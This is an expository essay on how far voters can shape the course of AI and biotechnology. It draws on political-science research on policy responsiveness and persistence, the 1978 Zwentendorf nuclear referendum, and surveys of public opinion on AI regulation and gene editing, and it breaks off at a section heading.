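# Electoral politics and the long-run course of AI and biotechnology

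## What it would take for voters to shape a technology

Democracies steer technologies through laws, budgets, licences and bans, and occasionally through direct votes by citizens. A technology's trajectory is what people build over decades, where and how fast they build it, and under what limits. Governments have tried to influence the trajectories of artificial intelligence (AI) and of biotechnology, the engineering of living things from microbes and crops to human embryos. Scientists also influence these trajectories by choosing what to work on, companies by choosing what to sell, investors and philanthropists by choosing what to fund, and civil servants by writing much of the detailed regulation. Voters may be able to overrule all these people, or the main decisions may already have been made by the time most voters hear of them.

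Polls on AI and biotechnology record what people want, but a good deal has to happen before public opinion changes what happens in laboratories. Political scientists have studied for decades how far policy follows public opinion. They have mostly looked at subjects such as taxes, welfare and defence, but their work is still the best place to start.

### From an opinion to a changed technology

For public opinion to alter a trajectory, four links have to hold:

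1. Voters form an opinion about the technology and express it.
2. Office-holders act on that opinion.
3. Their action produces a rule, such as a law, a ban, a budget or a licensing condition.
4. The rule changes what scientists and companies do.

Voters can mistakenly vote against their own views. In February 1979 the Swiss voted on an initiative that would have given people living near a planned nuclear plant a say over it. The initiative lost by 965,927 votes to 920,480. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss national votes, a survey just after the vote found that about 15% of the No voters interviewed thought they had voted against building nuclear plants, when they had in fact rejected a measure that would have made them harder to build. Fifteen per cent of the No vote is about 145,000 people, and the margin was about 45,000. If the confusion ran only in that direction, it was large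 enough to reverse the popular majority. The initiative also needed a majority of the cantons, and it won only nine of 23.

Office-holders can ignore public opinion on one issue because each voter has a single vote for a legislator and must use it to express views on hundreds of issues. A politician who defies most constituents on gene editing but pleases them on petrol prices will probably be re-elected. Even when office-holders want to act, they may never produce a rule. In most legislatures, blocking a measure is easier than passing one, and a committee, a second chamber, a veto or a court can each stop it. Officials can also write regulations that are weaker than the law they are meant to carry out.

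A rule may pass and still leave the technology much as it was. Companies can move the work abroad, or engineers can switch to a technique that the rule does not name. Legislators may also forbid something that nobody was going to build. In that case the technology would have developed the same way without the rule, although the rule looks like a success because the public wanted a limit and got one.

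### Two ways an election can matter

Voters sometimes choose a technology policy. They do so most directly through a ballot measure, a proposal put to a public vote by petition or by a legislature, as in the American votes on data centres in November 2026. More rarely, a candidate wins because of a stance on a technology. At other times voters choose a government because of prices, immigration or the incumbent's character, and its technology policy comes with it. Such an election can change a technology a great deal even though voters' opinions of the technology did not affect the result.

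Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, drew a related distinction for the US House of Representatives. Voters affect policies if competition for votes moves both candidates towards the centre, so that even a losing party pulls the winner towards compromise. They merely elect policies if politicians cannot make believable promises to moderate, because the vote then only decides whose fixed position prevails.

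A related paper, *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, tested the two views on House votes from 1946 to 1994. Which party wins a very close election is almost random, and holding the seat sharply raises a party's chance of winning it next time. If competition moderates politicians, a large change in their chance of winning should change how they vote. Representatives' votes did not seem to respond, which fitted the other view better. LSE (2015), research published on the London School of Economics' politics blog, examined how long the effects of these close results last. A candidate who wins narrowly gains the advantages of incumbency, keeps winning, and votes in much the same way for decades, even in a moderate district that disagrees. The researchers looked for signs that senior legislators move towards their districts' views and found none.

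So in Congress, at least, the set of positions that voters elect seems to matter more than the pressure they exert afterwards. It is less clear how far this applies to technology. The studies use roll-call votes of all kinds, which mostly divide the parties along familiar lines. The parties may not yet have a position on a new technology, which would leave representatives freer to listen to both constituents and others.

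Holding a separate referendum on one issue may not give the majority the policy it wants. *Pandora's Ballot Box* (2022) presents a mathematical model of two-party competition with an old partisan issue and a newly emerging one. Under some conditions, a non-binding referendum on the emerging issue lowers the chance that policy on it ends up where the majority wants it. For some parameter values, it lowers the chance on the old issue as well. One reason is that the referendum changes what the parties still have to contest in the general election, and therefore which party has the advantage. The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

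### Who is watching, and when

Somebody has to propose an option before anyone can vote on it. Agenda-setting is influence over which questions and options decision-makers consider. It is easy to miss because it leaves few traces. If no minister hears of a possible regulation, there is no defeated bill or recorded vote. Outside groups, which are organisations that try to change policy but are not part of government or a political party, do much of this work. Who funds these groups often helps explain which options they propose.

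Salience is how much an issue matters to people, compared with other issues, when they vote. Someone may tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI more strictly and then vote entirely on the cost of housing. A politician who knows this can ignore that person's answer with little risk of losing their vote.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business power depends on salience, or how much attention voters pay to an issue. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on corporate takeovers, a subject that most voters found dull, and found that corporate managers largely got the rules they wanted. In such "quiet politics", he argues, expertise brings more influence than votes do. Politicians gain nothing from mastering a technical subject on which no voter will judge them, so they rely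 on the people who already understand it, who often sit on the committees that draft the rules. When an issue becomes prominent, as executive pay did, parties take sides and politicians who side with managers begin to lose votes. Culpepper wrote about managers, but the logic seems to cover any organised group with scarce expertise, including research scientists.

New technologies get little public attention for most of their early life, and a second difficulty arises in the same period. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which way. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. One of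 his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

Together, the two arguments are discouraging for voters. When a rule would be easiest to impose, hardly anyone outside the field is paying attention, and those who are usually have a stake. An accident, a scandal or a determined campaign can draw public attention to a technology early, and a legislature can act before an industry exists to resist it. But voters need something like this to happen, because public concern by itself tends to rise late.

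### Does policy follow the public at all?

All this would matter little if governments ignored ordinary voters, and the most famous finding in the field is that the American government does. *Testing Theories of American Politics*, published in 2014 by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 proposed policy changes on which pollsters had questioned Americans between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens had estimated the share in favour among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and had checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Gilens and Page used the 50th percentile to represent the average citizen and the 90th to represent the economic elite, and added the positions of interest groups. They then estimated the influence of each with the others held constant. The average citizen's coefficient was 0.03, close to zero,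 compared with 0.76 for the elite and 0.56 for interest groups. In a later reply to critics on Election Law Blog, they restated the result as less well-off Americans having "essentially no influence over what their government does".

They studied responsiveness, which is how much the chance that a policy is adopted rises as public support for it rises. Congruence is whether policy matches majority opinion at a given moment, for whatever reason. A government can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if popular proposals pass more often than unpopular ones but most of the popular ones still fail, policy is responsive but often incongruent. A representation gap is a lasting difference between what most voters say they want on an issue and actual policy.

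Measuring responsiveness to one income group is hard because the groups mostly agree. Across the 1,779 proposals, support at the 90th income percentile correlates at 0.94 with support at the 50th and at 0.84 with support at the 10th. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall in perfect step.) When policy follows one group, it will therefore seem to follow the others too. In work that led up to the 2014 article, Gilens addressed this by keeping only proposals with a preference gap, meaning that support in two groups differed by more than ten percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, that left 723 proposals. Among these, adoption rose clearly with support from the affluent (a slope of 0.46) and hardly at all with support from the poor (0.02).

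Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalysed the data and traced this contrast to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups vanishes or reverses in the pooled data. In an invented example, the rich and the poor differ by 20 points on each of 400 proposals.

| Proposals | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Number adopted |
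|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that the rich like better | 30% | 50% | 30 |
| 100 that the rich like better | 50% | 70% | 40 |
| 100 that the poor like better | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 100 that the poor like better | 70% | 50% | 30 |

Among the proposals that the rich like better, adoptions rise from 30 to 40 in 100 when support among the poor rises from 30% to 50%. Among those that the poor like better, a 20-point rise in support from the poor also brings ten more adoptions. Across all 400 proposals, however, 30 of 100 pass at 30% support among the poor, 60 of 200 at 50%, and 30 of 100 at 70%. The adoption rate is 30% at every level, so the poor appear to have no influence. As support among the rich increases, the adoption rate for the same 400 proposals climbs from 20% to 30% to 40%.

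The flat line arises because the proposals with the most support among the poor are mainly those that the poor like better than the rich do, and these have a lower baseline rate of adoption, which cancels the effect of the extra support. Enns found the same conditions in the real data. Proposals that the affluent liked better passed more often at any given level of support, there were more of them, and the ten-point rule pushed the two kinds of proposal towards opposite ends of the scale.

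To check whether this could account for the whole finding, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 each. Gilens's method gave a typical slope of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent in these datasets, almost the same as the published figures. When Enns allowed for the different starting points in the real data, the slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

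Enns warns against reading those last two numbers as proof of political equality. The invented table is consistent with both groups having equal influence, if the proposals that the rich prefer have a ten-point advantage for some other reason, such as business backing. It is equally consistent with only the rich having influence, since adoption in the table tracks their support perfectly. When Enns simulated policy that followed the rich alone, the corrected method still indicated that the poor had influence. The groups' preferences overlap too much for these data to show which group policy follows.

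The 2014 article used a statistical model of all the proposals rather than the preference-gap method, so Simpson's paradox does not refute it. The model also corrected for errors in measuring opinion. Enns argues that the results change greatly with the assumed size of the errors that the income groups' measurements share, that nobody knows the true size, and that the figure Gilens used is almost certainly too high. Other researchers had already found smaller differences than Gilens. Enns cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with the votes of rich and poor neighbourhoods on the same proposals. It found no general pattern of lower-income neighbourhoods being less well represented.

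The data can support an estimate for the public as a whole alongside organised interests, whose positions barely correlate with the public's. Enns estimated coefficients of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. Because each measure runs from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 3.11 means that going from the least to the most popular proposal multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22. For business groups the multiple is about 11. The difference between the public and business could be due to chance, so the sensible reading is that both matter and neither clearly outweighs the other. Enns adds that nobody can know whether this is the true model.

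None of this evidence covers the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn between them. Such a family's preferences are no guide to what billionaires want. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they attributed to the affluent belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their data don't measure those people's preferences. This is a serious gap for the study of technology, because founders and investors with large fortunes can pay for research, lobbying and campaigns themselves.

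There is another gap in the evidence at the agenda-setting stage. All 1,779 proposals were prominent enough for a polling company to ask about them. The data leave out issues that pollsters never asked about, and there are many of these in a technology's early years. Enns's result gives good reason to think that American policy responds to the public on matters the public has heard of, but it is much weaker evidence about matters that get little attention.

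### How long a decision lasts

A technology develops over decades, so a vote shapes its course only if the vote's effects survive the next few governments. Economists use the term "policy persistence" for the effect of a decision today on whether a policy is in force decades later. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured it for American states by collecting the later history of more than 800 state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900 (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

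He needed close referendums because the obvious comparison misleads. Policies that pass are more popular than policies that fail, and popular policies would probably be in force later whatever happened in a particular vote. A regression discontinuity design gets around this by using the sharp line between passing and failing:

1. Keep only the referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which is usually 50%.
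2. Inside that band, treat the result as close to luck. Rain, or a rival contest on the same ballot, can carry a measure from 49.8% to 50.2%, so the narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike on average in popularity, cost and subject.
3. Follow every policy forward and record whether it, or a version of it, is operative 20, 40 or 100 years later.
4. Compare the share in force just above the threshold with the share just below it. Since little else differs between the two sets, the jump at the line is the effect of having passed.

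A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed are in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed, a gap of more than 40 percentage points. Many of the policies that failed are adopted within the first years or decades, when supporters try again, but few are adopted after that. The pattern looks much the same across subjects and political leanings.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds as they grew used to a policy, or that policies built their own support by creating beneficiaries who defended them. Falling salience best fits the pattern of persistence. A policy gets onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its ordinary level, and few people care enough to repeal a law that passed or revive one that failed. Consistent with this, policies that affected many people directly, or drew more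 news coverage before the campaign, persisted less. Low public attention therefore protects voters' old decisions as well as business arrangements, and many policies are in place, or absent, for reasons that have little to do with what the electorate wants now.

It also gives power to whoever proposes a policy first. Freitas-Groff estimates that successfully proposing a policy affects later law about 50% more than passing a proposal already on the ballot, because for many policies nobody else would have made the proposal.

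It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI or biotechnology. Close votes concern policies that about half the voters want. A policy with broad support is more likely to pass eventually anyway, and Freitas-Groff's simulations put the century-long effect about a quarter lower for measures with more than 55% support. The 100-year figure can only be based on referendums from roughly the first two decades of the twentieth century. Congress also seems to behave somewhat differently from the states, since its failed proposals often return and pass in a weaker form. Finally, a policy counts as persistent if the law is still in effect, even if it no longer matters, as when a law limits a laboratory technique that no laboratory still uses.

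Persistence also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. People who make rules in a technology's early years know little about its effects, and if those rules last as long as the referendums in this study, they may still be in force after most of the people who made them have died.

### Zwentendorf

Austria's vote on nuclear power on 5 November 1978 illustrates each step by which voters can shape a technology, although it was unusual because it concerned a single building. The Austrian parliament unanimously backed a nuclear power station in the 1960s. Construction began in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometres upstream from Vienna. The reactor would have a capacity of about 700 megawatts and supply roughly a tenth of the country's electricity, and two more plants were planned to follow.

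There was little public debate about nuclear power for most of that time. In recordings held by the Österreichische Mediathek, the national audio-visual archive, a few broadcasts from 1976 reported that the plant would soon start up and warned of the consequences for the electricity supply if it did not. Within a year broadcasts were covering an increasingly bitter national argument, above all about radioactive waste, and by 1978 the coverage resembled that of an election campaign. The government had helped to start the argument with a campaign in 1976 to educate citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The public discussion that followed led to large demonstrations in 1977.

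A small number of people with little money put Austria's nuclear plant on the political agenda. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an audio guide from the House of Austrian History in Vienna, credits small local groups and describes an early protest in which eight people walked across Austria. The opponents' umbrella organisation, the Initiative of Austrian Nuclear Power Plant Opponents, funded its brochure and newspaper with private members' money and sales. The issue then moved into party politics. In 1977 the conservative People's Party, then in opposition, withdrew its support for the plant. The youth organisation of the governing Social Democrats proposed a referendum.

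The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, firmly supported the plant. He first tried to win over individual People's Party members for a decision in parliament, as hdgö's *1974–1978* describes, and turned to a referendum when that failed. According to the Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation association that welcomed the outcome, the government took a clear Yes for granted. Then Kreisky hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost, which made the referendum partly a vote on him as well as the reactor, and People's Party members became especially active on the No side.

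The No side won by 30,068 votes, with 1,606,777 (50.47%) to 1,576,709 (49.53%), on a turnout of 64%. If about 15,000 of the more than five million registered voters had switched from No to Yes, the reactor would have been started.

With a margin that small, Kreisky's hint could easily have decided the result, and even opponents of the plant have often believed that it did. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, disputes this with a poll from the summer of 1980. A research institute asked 1,500 Austrians how they would vote if the question came up again that Sunday, and 52.5% were still against the plant. By then Kreisky's future no longer depended on the answer, because he had stayed in office and his party had won the general election of May 1979 with an enlarged majority. The poll makes it less likely that the No was only a protest against him. But it cannot show how 15,000 people made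 up their minds in 1978, and with a sample of 1,500 the true figure could have been anywhere from 50% to 55%. In the 1979 election, voters returned the chancellor whose energy policy they had just rejected, so without a separate vote on Zwentendorf they would probably have got both Kreisky and the reactor.

Less than six weeks after the referendum, on 15 December 1978, Austria's parliament unanimously passed a law forbidding the use of nuclear fission to supply the country's energy. Many of its members had supported the plant before the referendum.

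The rule's margin was well within the range of close votes that Freitas-Groff studied, and like the policies in his data it lasted, though in this case the issue did not simply fade from view. Kreisky and the Social Democratic government that followed him explored ways to open the plant, and hdgö credits the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 with ending those plans. But according to *After the referendum*, a history on the plant's own website, the shareholders had agreed to liquidate the operating company in March 1985, a year before Chernobyl, and had begun to sell the fuel rods. The venture had cost 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion. After seven years with an idle plant, the owners had apparently given up on it before the accident ended the political efforts to open it. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law.

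Austria might have given up nuclear power even without its referendum. Italy had working reactors in 1986 but closed them after a referendum in 1987, while West Germany and Switzerland kept theirs running for decades. If Zwentendorf had started up in 1979, it could have closed early or run for decades too, so the vote prevented at least several years of nuclear generation and quite possibly forty.

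As Collingridge would have predicted, the voters' decision came late and was expensive. A refusal in 1971 would have cost almost nothing, but hardly anyone was asking for one then. The utilities built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf. The decision also applied only in Austria, and some of the staff trained for Zwentendorf found jobs in Germany's nuclear industry.

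## The gap between public opinion and policy on AI and biotechnology

Austrians decided by referendum whether to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. For AI and biotechnology, most evidence of what the public wants comes from surveys, and the results depend partly on whom pollsters ask and how they word the question.

### What people say about AI

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults how fast AI was developing in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 8% said too slow, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Respondents came from a probability panel, which NORC recruits at random rather than from volunteers, and the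 margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

Other polls have found similar results. The share of respondents who said AI is advancing too quickly was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026). Six in ten registered voters said the same in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

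Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in general terms. He left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly inaccurate. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its random panel. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's, from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

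*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the AP-NORC respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half thought promoting innovation was that important, and slightly fewer thought competing with China was.

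Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. Positive feelings about it outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people who like AI may still want rules for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 and found strong support for regulation in all seven countries.

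To find out what kind of regulation people preferred, they ran a conjoint experiment, which works like this:

1. Each person sees two invented proposals side by side. Each proposal combines an aim (innovation or safety), an authority (government or technology companies) and a level (national or international).
2. The researchers vary the combinations and ask which proposal the person prefers.
3. They compare how often people choose proposals with a given feature, such as safety, with how often they choose proposals with the alternative.

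People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People chose safety more often in every country, though in China the difference could have been due to chance. The overall preference for safety was clear but much less lopsided than in direct questions, probably because people were weighing other features at the same time. The samples matched national quotas for age, gender and education but were not random.

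### What the law requires

Congress has passed no general law requiring companies to make their most advanced AI models safe, although some states have their own laws. Lundgren and Tallberg compared their respondents' preferences with the approaches of the United States, China and the EU. They judged the American emphasis on innovation and the market least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. China's approach fits its citizens' preference for government authority, and the EU's is the closest match overall.

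In the seven-country experiment, British respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election pledged binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority, but by the end of 2025 ministers had not introduced a bill. Probably few people chose Labour because of this pledge, so ministers could postpone it with little political risk.

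The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most extensive AI law. It bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It also sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Its stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause a few months earlier. The delay would leave the law's aims in place, so it would widen the gap between public opinion and policy only temporarily.

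### Where biotechnology differs

Public opinion on biotechnology depends heavily on its purpose. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% of Americans said that changing a baby's genes before birth would be appropriate to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. 60% said the same about lowering the risk of a disease later in life, and only 19% about making the baby more intelligent. Since the end of 2015, Congress has attached a rider to its budget laws that forbids the Food and Drug Administration from spending money on reviewing any proposal to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, whatever the purpose. The rider is consistent with majority opinion on editing for intelligence but seems to contradict majority opinion on editing for disease.

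But 65% of respondents in the same survey said that testing on human embryos to develop these techniques would take medical technology too far, and researchers could hardly make the treatment safe any other way. Most Americans therefore approved of the treatment but opposed the research it would require, and no law could satisfy both majorities. When Pew asked in 2021 whether widespread use of gene editing to reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good for society, 30% said it would be a good idea, 30% said it would be a bad one, and 39% were not sure. It is hard to conclude from these figures that policy defies public opinion.

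Opinion on embryo research is more favourable when pollsters mention medicine. For years about six in ten Americans have told Gallup that medical research using stem cells from human embryos is morally acceptable. Federal law denies public funding to research that destroys embryos but does not ban it, so policy is stricter than majority opinion but not completely opposed to it.

In a Pew survey of 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% thought genetically modified food unsafe and 13% thought it safe. Policy and opinion agree fairly well in most of the EU, where approval is difficult and farmers grow almost no modified crops. In the United States, 38% thought the food unsafe and 27% thought it safe, yet farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land. Someone who thinks a food unsafe may want it labelled rather than banned, so this contrast overstates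 the gap between opinion and policy.

### Wording and who pays for the poll

The biotechnology figures suggest that the gap on AI may also come from the survey questions, a possibility that several surveys help to check. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group that campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles surveys by many organisations. In these surveys, the balance between support for more and less control of AI varies a great deal.

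| Source | The choice | More control | Less control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation (US likely voters, 2026) | 78% | 8% |
| Labow | AI is developing too fast, or too slowly (US adults, 2026) | 64% | 8% |
| Stanford HAI | Federal regulation will not go far enough, or will go too far (US, 2025) | 41% | 27% |
| Stanford HAI | Protect industries through regulation, or advance science and medicine through AI (21 countries) | 41% | 58% |

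The wording explains much of the difference between the first and last rows, because each question made its sponsor's preferred answer more attractive. In the advocacy group's poll, the standards were meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, and the alternative put all responsibility on users. The question in the last row comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted with Google, which sells AI. It contrasted advances in medicine with "protecting industries", which is not why most supporters of regulation want it.

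Neither poll alone is a reliable measure of the gap. Pollsters with no obvious stake, such as Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC, also find far more concern than enthusiasm, but they mostly ask about feelings and priorities. On the most neutral question about regulation, in the third row, the most common answer fell short of a majority. The public's unease about AI is therefore better established than the size of the majority for any particular law.

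The advocacy poll is more useful for comparing responses to its own questions. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, 38% did. A group could have made support for a ban look stronger or weaker by publishing only one of these results. Stating costs has a similar effect. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

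### Weakly held opinions

About a third of Americans in the 2025 regulation survey answered "not sure" when asked whether the government will do too much or too little, which is a lot for such a question. Many others presumably answered without knowing what the law already required. A sceptic could say the public has no firm opinion for policy to depart from.

People without an opinion don't seem to be inflating the share who say AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's survey, the same three answers got 64%, 27% and 8%, which together cover almost everyone. The "too fast" share is nearly identical, so Pew's unsure respondents would apparently have chosen one of the other two answers otherwise. The surveys were seven months apart, so this is only suggestive.

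Concern has also grown as people have learned more. According to Stanford HAI, 47% of American adults in 2025 had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022. In the seven-country study, people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, which suggests that the concern does not come mostly from ignorance.

Party loyalty may be a bigger threat to the stability of these opinions. In YouGov's late May 2026 poll, Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly (71% and 66%). In AP-NORC's September poll, they were 22 points apart. The pollsters use different methods, which could account for some of this. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. President Trump had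 argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and some Republicans may be following him. If so, public opinion could move closer to policy without any change in the technology or the law.

### Low salience and the choice of rule

Few voters can use an election to express even a firm view on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said they trusted neither. A voter who wants stricter rules but sees no difference between the parties has no reason to base her vote on AI. These are the conditions for what Culpepper calls quiet politics, in which business groups have more influence over policy because voters pay little attention to the issue.

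Low salience helps to explain how a gap between opinion and policy survives, but it doesn't show that the gap is imaginary, since people can want a rule without voting on it. A government with limited time may reasonably deal first with what voters care about most, which limits what one should expect from policy on other issues. AI can become more salient when it affects household bills. Ortutay and Sanders note that by October 2026 data centres had become prominent in major races in the American midterm elections.

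A majority for "regulation" could also break up once people have to choose a rule. The forced choices in the AI Policy Institute poll test this directly:

- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.
- A temporary ban on such systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Voters therefore prefer standards to either a ban or no regulation, and they prefer a ban to no regulation. A fifth of voters preferred a ban to standards, but supporters of both mostly agree that doing nothing is worse. The wording favours regulation, so the margins are probably too large, but it would have to distort the results greatly to reverse a 46-point lead.

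People agree less about who should make the rules. In the same poll, half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI. In the seven-country study, Brazilians slightly preferred that technology companies regulate themselves, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Respondents from all seven countries combined were about equally happy with government and company authority over AI in the workplace.

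Many Americans who want AI regulated don't trust the government to do it. In a 2025 Ipsos survey reproduced by Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Opponents of a particular bill could use this distrust against it, even among voters who favour regulation in general.

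Surveys indicate that most Americans want the federal government to impose some requirements on the companies building the most advanced AI, but no general federal law does so. The surveys are not enough to determine what a detailed law should contain. It is too early to tell how long this gap between opinion and policy will last, because surveys of public concern go back only a few years and Congress often takes longer than that to act.

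### Politicians' mistaken beliefs about their voters

A gap can persist because politicians don't know it exists. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians and candidates in 2012 and 2014, almost all at state level. They asked respondents what share of people in their own district supported various policies, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion based on a large academic survey.

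Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans overestimated the most. On some questions, including gun control, the average error was more than 20 percentage points. In districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed that their constituents opposed it by three to one. Politicians with more liberal districts still generally gave more liberal estimates. Policy based on these estimates could therefore follow differences in opinion between districts and still be more conservative than most constituents wanted.

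The researchers suspect that politicians overestimate how conservative the public is because Republicans contact them more often. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. A politician who judges opinion by phone calls and town hall meetings will therefore get a distorted picture. The bias may be more general than this explanation implies, since later interviews with 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland found that most of them also overestimated how conservative the public was.

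Members of Congress rely heavily on their staff, who also misjudge public opinion. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) reports an August 2016 survey that asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors about five policies, including the minimum wage and limits on carbon pollution. On all five, staff misjudged opinion in their districts or states, often thinking it more conservative than it was. Yet 80% said that constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to their recommendations. Staff who had more contact with business and conservative groups made larger errors, and so did those whose own views were further from their constituents'.

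Two experiments within the survey suggest that contact with organised groups contributes to the gap. In the first, staff read letters about a policy and judged those from businesses to be more representative of constituents' views than those from ordinary constituents. The second was a list experiment, which lets people admit to something awkward without saying so directly. Staff saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. A random half saw one additional statement, that they had changed their mind about legislation after a group donated to their Member. The difference between the two halves' average counts gives an estimate of the share of staff for whom this was true, about 45%.

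That estimate is rough because only 101 people from 91 offices answered the survey, a response rate of 9.6%, and each half of the list experiment had at most about 50 people. Democratic offices were also somewhat overrepresented. The finding that staff misread their constituents is better supported, because it matches the much larger study of state politicians.

These studies predate the public debate about AI and did not ask about it, so the error on AI may differ in size or even direction. But the same mechanisms could easily apply. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas says that officials, lobbyists and media figures all tend to overestimate how much the public agrees with them. On AI, the people most likely to advise legislators have very different views from the public. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI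 reproduces, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. In the seven-country study, people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. An adviser who assumes that the public shares his colleagues' opinions will underestimate public concern about AI.

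Information about constituents' opinions probably helps when it reaches a legislator before a vote, but offices seldom look for it. Broockman and Skovron cite earlier field experiments in which a single poll of constituents, or a few dozen calls from them, changed how legislators voted. PoliSciData's *Beyond the Dashboard* describes two later experiments in which researchers invited legislative offices to look at accurate data on their constituents' opinions. Few did, and legislators continued to misjudge their voters.

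Misperception is only part of the explanation, because many politicians want regulation themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that most local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 supported government oversight of AI. Among Republican officials, support reached a majority only in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. Local officials cannot pass federal laws, but their answers suggest that many politicians share the public's view and are held back by something else, such as the number of places in Congress where opponents can stop a bill.

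### What governments hear when they ask

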